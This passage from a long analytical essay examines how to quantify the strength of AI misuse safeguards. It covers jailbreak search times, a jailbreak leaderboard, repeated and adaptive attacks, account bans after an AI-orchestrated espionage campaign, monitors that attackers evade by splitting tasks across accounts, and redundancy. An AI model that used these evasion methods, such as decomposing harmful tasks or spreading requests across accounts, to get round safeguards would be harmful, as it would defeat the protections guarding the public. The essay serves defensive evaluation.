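With 30 hours of searching a day, an average search time of 90 hours and three days to repair, Heron is open 63% of the time. Either doubling the search time to 180 hours or halving the repair time reduces this to 39%. To reach the 10–20% of days that Anthropic expected for Claude Opus 4, Heron would need an average search time of roughly 400 to 850 hours. With an average search time of six hours, it would be open practically all the time.

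These assumptions are crude, because few outsiders are as skilled as AISI's experts, and a private jailbreak may work for months but help only one group. Still, a module that relies on the safeguards needs both the time to find a jailbreak and the time to fix it, because the first alone isn't enough to calculate how often the safeguards are down.

### Why the measure is still useful

Attackers have to spend time searching for a jailbreak. This search time forms the first part of the evasion-cost curve in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, so a developer can use it in a risk estimate with fewer assumptions than a block rate needs. Because the testers can change their approach when something fails, a developer also can't improve the result just by tuning its classifiers on a stored set of prompts.

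Delay has some value even if every safeguard eventually fails. AISI notes that the cost of building a model with a given capability has historically fallen quickly, so poorly protected equivalents will probably appear. Strong defences on the leading models can give society time to prepare before then. But society would need months or years, and a safeguard that experts can break in a few hours does not provide that by itself.

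Time to a universal jailbreak is probably best for comparing versions of one system. Each test must use the same access, request set and standard of success, and equally skilled testers. If Heron's testers took 40 hours on one version without classifier feedback and 20 hours on the next version with it, the feedback alone could explain the drop.

Equal skill is the hardest condition to meet because testers improve with practice. When a more skilled team takes longer to find a jailbreak, the increase in time understates how much the safeguards have improved. If the time stays the same, the developer can't tell whether the new safeguards had no effect or offset the team's gain in skill. The developer could instead have new teams attack the old and new versions in the same month, with the same tools, and compare their times.

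## The FAR.AI leaderboard and why block rates fall when attackers adapt

AISI's search times depend on who does the searching, which makes them hard to compare across companies. In July 2026 FAR.AI tried a cheaper method that treats every model alike. It ran a fixed set of attacks against the flagship models of four companies and counted how many worked as universal jailbreaks. It found none in two of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in which experts did find universal jailbreaks.

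### How the test worked

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The testers collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because companies tend to patch the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. The 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500.

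Each attack had to get answers to harmful requests from a set of 360, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests are for technical details with almost no innocent use. The other half are less technical, but their harmful purpose is obvious. FAR.AI applies its three-quarters rule for universal jailbreaks to each domain separately.

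Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded fewer than four times. It tested the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, then on the full 72. The first screen probably removed few universal jailbreaks, since one that works on 75% of requests would have only about a 3% chance of being dropped.

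The grading is a bigger problem. FAR.AI used three automated graders and counted an attack as successful only when all three criteria were met. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the graders wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. In biology, they missed a third of successful attacks. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67% and fall short of the three-quarters rule. The misses can't be perfectly even, because FAR.AI found ten universal biological jailbreaks in an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed 11% of successful attacks.

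### Counts and costs

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Expertise made attacks much more effective against the two weaker models. About 77% of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Expert-guided and random attacks tended to succeed in the same domains (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

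Although the totals don't show it, random search found no universal biological jailbreak in any of the four models, and expert guidance found none in Grok 4.5 either. A safeguard module for Grok 4.5 that covered only biological weapons could therefore cite the same clean result as one for Fable 5, though the same doubt about the graders would apply.

The $58 and $278 are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing its spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, but has to confirm that it works reliably. FAR.AI estimates that finding and confirming one would cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, where the estimate for a single confirmed jailbreak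 is $206. All these figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound with 95% confidence, assuming a universal jailbreak exists. FAR.AI reports the same bound wherever its search found none, including biology in Grok 4.5, so the figure can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger. Many attacks could also remain undiscovered. Even if a test of 1,000 random combinations finds no universal jailbreak, about 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal, which would be 300,000 out of 100 million.

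### The Minimal Standard

According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, a developer should have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably yields usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

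The standard relies on publicly described defences that several developers already use in their products. A developer whose model fails therefore can't claim that the problem is unsolved, and the failure is strong evidence of weak engineering.

Passing is much weaker evidence of security, so FAR.AI treats it as a minimum. The standard omits many jailbreak methods and harms outside its five domains. FAR.AI tested the models only through chat requests, so its results don't cover long tasks in which a model uses tools. It also didn't check whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone.

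If Heron passed, its safeguards team could offer a contract covering only people who combine public techniques without adjusting them to Heron. A risk assessor could use it for unskilled attackers, but it would not support Heron's existing 13-hour guarantee, which covers experienced red teamers.

### Static tests and adaptive attackers

FAR.AI's attacks are static, meaning the testers fixed them in advance. Some include a second message, but its wording doesn't depend on the model's answer. An adaptive attacker queries the model repeatedly and uses its responses to improve the attack. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks for a later version because each needs its own search against a live model, which would be far too expensive across 1,500 attacks and hundreds of requests. It acknowledges that adaptive attacks can work particularly well against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making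 progress.

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 1,500 attacks that FAR.AI had fixed in advance, but it failed against people who could keep working on it until something succeeded. Five days after the leaderboard's launch, AI Frontiers published an article, co-written by FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, mentioning a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. AISI's experts also found universal jailbreaks for it.

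Cisco's threat researchers tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with adaptive conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from low single digits with single prompts to nearly 25% with conversations, and against Gemini 3 Pro from about 18% to 73%. The rates for Anthropic's Claude models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. For more than half the models, the two rates differed by at least 15 percentage points.

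For three Amazon models, though, the success rate went down. Adaptation alone can't explain that, because an adaptive attacker can always begin with the single prompt. The two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their requests or grading, and the same difference could explain part of the increase in the other models. I would not use Cisco's figures to convert a static block rate into an adaptive one.

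In the same study, attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time with reasoning off and roughly half as often with it on. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning levels, so its counts may understate how vulnerable both models are at ordinary settings.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest reason for a block rate to fall is that attackers can try again. As in the first calculation for Heron, k independent attempts that each have a chance p of success produce at least one success with probability

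1 − (1 − p)^k.

If safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts, each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.001. The chance of at least one success is then about 63% over 1,000 attempts and 99.3% over 5,000. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can automate thousands of attempts.

This calculation assumes that all harmful requests are equally well protected, but an attacker's odds of success vary widely between them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all prompts, that chance shrank much more slowly, because a small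 share of prompts had tiny odds of success on each attempt. A small Llama model was the exception, because attackers could break it on every prompt within their budget and so no highly resistant prompts slowed the average.

Feng and colleagues describe the spread of odds with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities that has two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). After a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that the attacker has broken is approximately

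1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so extra attempts achieve little.

The following three systems all have a block rate of 99.9% on the first attempt:

| Attempts per request | Every request has a 0.1% chance | Beta distribution, α = 0.1, β = 99.9 | One request in ten has a 1% chance, the rest none |
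|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 21% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 33% | 10% |

For a given average, unequal odds always help the defender in this kind of table, but they may not help on the requests that matter. In the last system, a persistent attacker will almost certainly break one request in ten, and a project that depends on one of those requests faces no real obstacle.

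When the odds of success vary across requests, a ranking can also reverse as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues found that one attack method did worse than another on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini but was ahead by the fifteenth. The same could happen when a developer compares two safeguards. Suppose one stops 99.9% of attempts on every request, while the other lets through half of all attempts on 2% of requests and none on the rest. The second blocks only 99% of attempts overall, so it fails ten times as often on the first try. After 5,000 attempts on each request, however, the attacker has broken 99.3% of requests under the first safeguard and 2% under the second.

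A developer can estimate the whole curve without making thousands of attempts on every request. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. A safeguard contract could therefore guarantee a success rate at a stated number of attempts. But the prediction applies only to the attack method, model and requests tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to the scale of a public deployment. It similarly relies on past queries being representative of future ones, but attackers who learn as they go will send different queries.

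### Feedback, sharing and fitted defences

Attackers can learn from failed attempts by comparing what the safeguards blocked with what they allowed. Their chance of success then rises from one attempt to the next, so the formula for independent attempts underestimates the risk. For comparison, a padlock with six dials has a million combinations, and guessing blindly takes about 500,000 tries on average. If each dial clicked at the right digit, 60 tries would be enough, though a refusal gives an attacker less information than a click.

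iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. That could come from learning or from repetition alone, and the article gives no figures that would separate them.

Sharing jailbreaks lowers the block rate even if most attackers learn nothing. Suppose 1,000 people each send Heron 20 harmful requests, and the safeguards stop 99.9% of them. About 20 of the 20,000 requests get through. If one person then finds a universal jailbreak that works on three quarters of requests, and 100 of the 1,000 people use it, about 1,518 requests get through. The block rate drops to 92.4%, although the safeguards haven't changed. A test that samples attempts from separate testers would miss this drop.

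Attackers share methods. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Some researchers publish their jailbreaks on social media to avoid signing the confidentiality agreements that developers' reward programmes require. Those agreements also leave unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

Finally, developers fit their defences to the attacks they know. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences against jailbreaks.

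 FAR.AI's experience with public jailbreaks fits the same pattern, since a patch for the exact wording often leaves the underlying method usable.

Developers could fit their defences to the leaderboard. A company could train its classifiers on the 67 techniques and bring its count down to zero while remaining vulnerable to others. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, which should help, but scores from different versions will then be hard to compare.

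### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his proof in May 2026.

He models guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every mathematical truth:

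1. A policy that forbids some prompts must forbid infinitely many, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. For any number n, there are only finitely many programs of length n or less. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is true that every program that outputs x is longer than n.
3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for at least one prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs and output the first prompt for which the checker verifies it.
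4. The length of that search program grows only with the logarithm of n, so for a large n the program is shorter than n. It would output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any prompt, even where it is true.

Vassilev concludes that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt. He extends the result to real models, which accept prompts of limited length, by assuming that possible harmful prompts far outnumber guardrails.

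The conclusion goes further than these steps support. They show that a checker can't prove certain facts about the length of the shortest program that produces a prompt, but a classifier can recognise a request for a weapon without those facts. A filter that blocks everything is finite and stops every attack, though it also makes the assistant useless. The practical conclusion is still plausible for useful assistants, because a request can be phrased in so many ways and AISI had broken every system it tested.

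Even if some prompt always works, we can't infer from its existence how much it would cost to find. The theorem applies equally to Grok 4.5, where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for about $58 each, and to Fable 5, where it found none. One successful prompt also isn't the same as a universal jailbreak. The proof would rule out a contract promising perfect safeguards, but it is compatible with Heron's 13-hour guarantee.

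### Patching and monitoring after release

Vassilev's proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a successful prompt, and a prompt that defeats the current rules may fail against later ones. In a NIST statement, he therefore recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates, and preparation to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

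Updating safeguards can make an attacker who keeps trying much less likely to succeed. An attacker who makes 100 attempts a week, each with a 0.1% chance of success, is more than 99% likely to succeed within a year if the safeguards stay the same. If the developer halves that chance every week, the attacker can expect at most 0.2 successes however long the attempts continue, and the chance of at least one success stays below about 18%. Halving the chance every week is optimistic, especially if the attacker is also improving, but safeguards can become more effective after release as well as less effective.

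Some evidence suggests that developers do make such changes. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biosecurity test change from day to day, which SecureBio takes as a sign that developers modify safeguards after release. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results on its leaderboard to more than a year of work on layered defences. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave was until recently fairly pessimistic about whether effective defences were possible.

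FAR.AI found ten universal biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the numbers in the other four domains were similar or higher in Grok 4.5. A relying module therefore can't rest on the assumption that a newer version is safer in every respect.

According to an article in AI Frontiers, developers can usually patch a jailbreak once they know about it, but many companies have no proper channel for reports. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

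Monitoring can help even without a report, because repeated attempts leave a record. If Heron's developer bans an account after 50 blocked requests, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt has only about a 5% chance of succeeding before the ban. Making 5,000 attempts would take about 100 accounts.

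## Account enforcement and the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

A rule that bans an account after 50 blocked requests works only if the safeguards recognise the requests as harmful. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered a group using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Each request, taken alone, looked like ordinary technical work. The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it and Anthropic banned its accounts, but it had already stolen data.

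### The campaign and the bans

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and claimed to be doing defensive security testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

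Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its findings on 13 November. A day later it corrected the attack's reported peak speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. At one technology company, Claude searched internal databases and picked out proprietary information. In other intrusions it extracted passwords and system configurations. There is also evidence that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning the Claude accounts would not have removed that access, so notifying the victims may have been as useful as the bans.

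Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. In Anthropic's examples, Claude takes one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness and two to six hours to extract a database. An attacker could therefore steal data within a day, even allowing time to move through the victim's network. A ten-day investigation can limit a campaign like this one, but it will usually come too late to protect the first victims.

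Several security researchers doubted the report. According to CyberScoop, Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders recognise the same attacker. Anthropic replied that it shares these privately with organisations that have agreements with it. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers a separate dispute over how much of the work Claude did alone.

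The missing evidence matters more for a safeguard claim than the dispute over autonomy. A reviewer must rely on Anthropic's statements for the number of targets and the timing of the bans, and can't check whether Anthropic found every account.

### From separate conversations to a ban

Account-level enforcement starts by combining weak signals. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts. When a new prompt arrives, a language model checks the collection to assess whether the user is pursuing something harmful.

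The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On harmful tasks that attackers had split into small questions, an off-the-shelf classifier that judged one prompt at a time scored 0.60. The better of two monitors scored 0.71 without the user's history and 0.86 with it. But false alarms rose sharply when harmful prompts made up only a small part of a user's history, and the researchers assumed that the developer could trace all of an attacker's prompts to the same user.

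The monitor can use only data that the developer has kept, so it could miss misuse by customers with zero-retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't store conversations. OpenAI requires such customers to set up "Private Safety Processing" before they can use its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber. The length of time a developer keeps data also limits how slow a campaign the monitor can detect, so the safeguard contract should treat a change to the retention period as a change to the product.

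When a monitor raises an alarm, OpenAI may block or slow the request, send it to a fallback model, or temporarily limit access. These responses, like warnings, do less damage than a ban when the monitor is wrong, but they leave an attacker with a working account. A ban ends that account's access, including to help that no classifier would have blocked. Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of all its bans in that period. It found these accounts through automated safeguards and human investigations.

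A banned attacker may continue with another provider, so reports to authorities and other companies can help where a ban can't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes sharing intelligence with both after disrupting operations between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, including lone individuals.

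### Identity checks and vetted access

Identity checks tie accounts to people, so a banned user can't simply open another account. They don't help much when an attacker takes over an account whose owner has already passed them. In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals stole an AI service key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the account in such a case also cuts off the legitimate customer.

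AI developers can also use identity checks to give security researchers more access than the public has. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity verification, and that OpenAI later added tiers for people who provide further proof that they are defenders. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

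The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals need a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key, and they must prove their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says this includes a government ID check. Approved Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Only Red users get fewer refusals from Astra, OpenAI's more tightly controlled model. Some blocks remain in both tiers, and OpenAI can withdraw approval if a user's security settings no longer qualify.

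The physical key makes a stolen password much less useful, but organisations join through a separate process and can connect their software with ordinary access keys. OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Cyber requests to approved network addresses, which should make a stolen access key harder to use elsewhere.

The verification process can fail too. OpenAI found a technical fault in its own, removed access for the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It did not say in its notice whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed verification.

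A vetted tier needs its own safeguard contract because its users are blocked less often and the developer relies more on knowing who they are. Heron's contract excludes the version for vetted researchers, so Heron's risk assessors would have to estimate its risk separately. The tier can also improve detection among ordinary users. If most legitimate penetration testers move to it, a long series of penetration-testing requests from an ordinary account becomes more suspicious.

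### Three quantities and a worked example

A developer could guarantee at least three things about this layer:

- **Time to detection:** the time from an attacker's first harmful request until the developer recognises the misuse.
- **Harmful requests fulfilled before a ban:** the number of useful answers an attacker gets from one account.
- **Cost of a replacement account:** the money and time a banned attacker needs to get back in.

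Suppose each harmful request to Heron has an independent 20% chance of triggering an immediate ban. The average number of requests an account makes is then

1/0.2 = 5,

and the fifth triggers the ban. If Heron withholds the answer to that request, the attacker gets four answers per account on average. With replacement accounts, the totals grow in proportion:

| Accounts used | Average requests made | Average requests fulfilled | Delay if a replacement takes three days | Delay if it takes one hour |
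|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | None | None |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 12 days | 4 hours |
| 20 | 100 | 80 | 57 days | 19 hours |
| 46 | 230 | 184 | 135 days | 45 hours |

The hypothetical pathogen project from the uplift model needed 60 days of work and 180 answers, which would take about 46 accounts. If bans were the only safeguard, attackers again persisted for 60 days on average, and each replacement account took three days to get, the project would take 195 days and the bans would remove about 99% of the uplift. If each replacement took an hour, the bans would remove about 3%. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, so almost all the protection comes from the time it takes to replace an account. The three-day case overstates the bans' effect if an attacker can prepare several accounts in advance.

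The calculation also assumes that bans are immediate. If a ban comes d seconds after the request that triggers it, and the attacker sends v requests per second, the account makes about

1/0.2 + vd

requests. At one request per second, a one-hour delay raises the average from 5 to 3,605. A developer that sends every suspected case to a human reviewer could easily lose most of the benefit against an automated attacker, unless it suspends the account during the review.

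As with evasion times, the average may hide large differences between attackers. If half of them have a 40% chance of being banned on each request and the other half have no chance, the second group will never need another account. A contract should therefore guarantee a high percentile, such as the number of answers that 95% of attackers would not exceed.

### Misuse spread across many accounts

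Attackers don't have to wait for a ban before using another account. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites two cases that Anthropic reported, though neither was a cyberattack. In the largest known campaign to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers, the operators had over 151 million exchanges with it in three months through more than 3,500 accounts. All the accounts used the same fixed prompt, which made them easy to connect. In the second case, a relay service, which passes other people's requests to the model, sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or only about six per account per day.

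Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested how well monitors detect cyberattacks split across accounts. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. Their alternative monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts and uses a language model to examine a group once enough suspicion has built up.

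| Simulated traffic | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmless conversations per harmful one | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 harmless conversations per harmful one | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 harmless conversations per harmful one | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 harmless conversations per harmful one | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |

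The cross-account monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. It clearly helps, but an attack counts as detected if the monitor refuses even one harmful request, and the attacker may already have made progress by then. On a popular product, harmless traffic outnumbers attacks by much more than 100 to one. At a million harmless conversations a day, a 1.47% false-alarm rate means 14,700 wrongful refusals. No developer could sensibly ban that many users a day, so banning a user requires stronger evidence than refusing a request.

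In a two-month exercise, six red teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor using 1,159 user identities. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts because attackers reused variants of the same attack across accounts. Account-level monitoring could therefore lengthen the search for a universal jailbreak, though strong jailbreaks and well-disguised work could still escape it.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, where the developer cannot connect the attacker's accounts and ordinary users ask for the same pieces of help. They used 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests that matched parts of those tasks. A policy was acceptable if it refused at most 1% of these harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies they tested stopped the attacks within those limits.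 On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and all had succeeded by the second.

They also derived the best possible result for a defender who knows exactly what each request provides but can't tell which user will combine the answers. If the attacker gets one attempt at each request, the lowest achievable success rate on the least protected task is

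max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the expected number of harmless requests that the defender blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. In their dataset D is 1,998, or 17.5% of the matching harmless requests. A defender who blocks only 1% of them, about 114, can therefore reduce the success rate only to about 94%. Repeated attempts make the defender's position worse still.

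The two 2026 results are compatible. Brown and colleagues mixed attacks with ordinary coding and web tasks, so the attacks shared features that set them apart. Sun and colleagues removed that distinction by including harmless requests for the same help. Real traffic probably lies between these conditions. A careless attacker is easier to catch than either average suggests, but a developer can't base a guarantee on attackers being careless. Sun and colleagues conclude that effective defences need something extra, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers.

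Dividing work among companies creates a further gap, because each company sees only its own share of the requests. Even with a better monitor of its own traffic, a developer would need information from its competitors to close this gap, and sharing whole conversations would raise serious privacy problems.

### What a developer can test

The 832 banned accounts show that Anthropic catches some attackers, but not what share it catches, because undetected misuse leaves no record that identifies it as misuse. A rise in bans could mean better detection or more misuse.

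Comparing two detection methods can provide a rough estimate. Suppose Heron's automated monitor finds 80 malicious accounts, its investigators separately find 50, and 40 accounts are on both lists. If the methods are independent, the estimated total is

80 × 50 / 40 = 100.

Together, the two methods have found 90 accounts, so an estimated 10 remain undetected. In practice, both methods probably find the most conspicuous attackers, which makes the overlap between them too large and the estimate too low.

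Heron's developer could instead plant simulated campaigns in its live traffic without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers caught all of 59 independent campaigns, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of campaigns of that kind, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. The same test would measure the time to detection and the number of requests answered before each ban. The result would not extend to campaigns better hidden than the planted ones.

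The cost of a replacement account is harder to establish, although the result in the worked example was 99% or 3% depending on it. Red teams can't lawfully use stolen identities, as the ban test in Clymer and colleagues' safety case showed. Another possible test is to slow a suspicious group of accounts at random times and see whether its work moves to other accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* found that a harmless team with backup accounts triggered this test 82–98% of the time, and the test took twelve weeks.

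Heron's developer could offer separate guarantees about misuse by people who use only their own identity and by people who buy or steal others. For the second group, it would need regular evidence from criminal markets about the price and supply of accounts. Without that evidence, whoever writes the relying module should assume that replacement accounts are cheap and that bans offer almost no protection against organised attackers.

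## The Knight and Leveson experiment and the multiplication of layers

A developer can multiply the failure rates of its safeguards to calculate how often they all fail together, but only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that a failure of one makes a failure of another no more likely. Software engineers once relied on the same assumption for N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote.

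### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed its own set of 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program. They estimate that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of real use.

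The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two tests. One Virginia program failed 323 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have been expected to share 0.3 failures, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs on which the Virginia program failed.

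Programmers could make the same mistakes without copying one another. About half of the faults involved more than one program. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for an angle of zero or 180 degrees, but not both.

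Redundancy still helped a lot. According to the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. A second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 54, whereas multiplying the failure rates would have predicted about 1,900. These are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some majority-vote trios of these programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

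### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said Knight and Leveson had tested casual classroom programming instead of the rigorous method, and that the experiment used a small problem, too little testing, and no strict rules to keep the programmers apart. In a later experiment at UCLA with six versions, Avizienis and a colleague found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance. Avizienis conjectured that his method would have eliminated most of the faults in Knight and Leveson's 27 programs.

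In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs were far more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average program failed on 27% of inputs, though Knight and Leveson concede that the inputs may have been unusually difficult. The critics also complained that the 1986 specification was only six pages long, compared with 64 pages in the later UCLA experiment. Knight and Leveson reply that the longer specification prescribed much of the design, which left the programmers less room to differ.

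Knight and Leveson's best point is that the UCLA group's count of identical faults doesn't test independence. Two programs defeat a vote when they fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. Many of the joint failures in the 1986 experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA group had tested independence in any other way.

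A NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, did test it. According to Knight and Leveson, its researchers, who included the critic John Kelly, ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. The complaint about scale is fairer. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had at most about 1,000 lines each, and they limit their conclusion to the one problem they studied. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Vouk and Lyu, who was one of the original critics, still call the correlation of faults debatable. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models make them cheap to write.

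Even with the dispute unsettled, the experiment is enough to show a reviewer of a safety case that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failure. A developer that multiplies the failure rates of its layers therefore has to provide evidence that they fail independently.

### Product plus covariance

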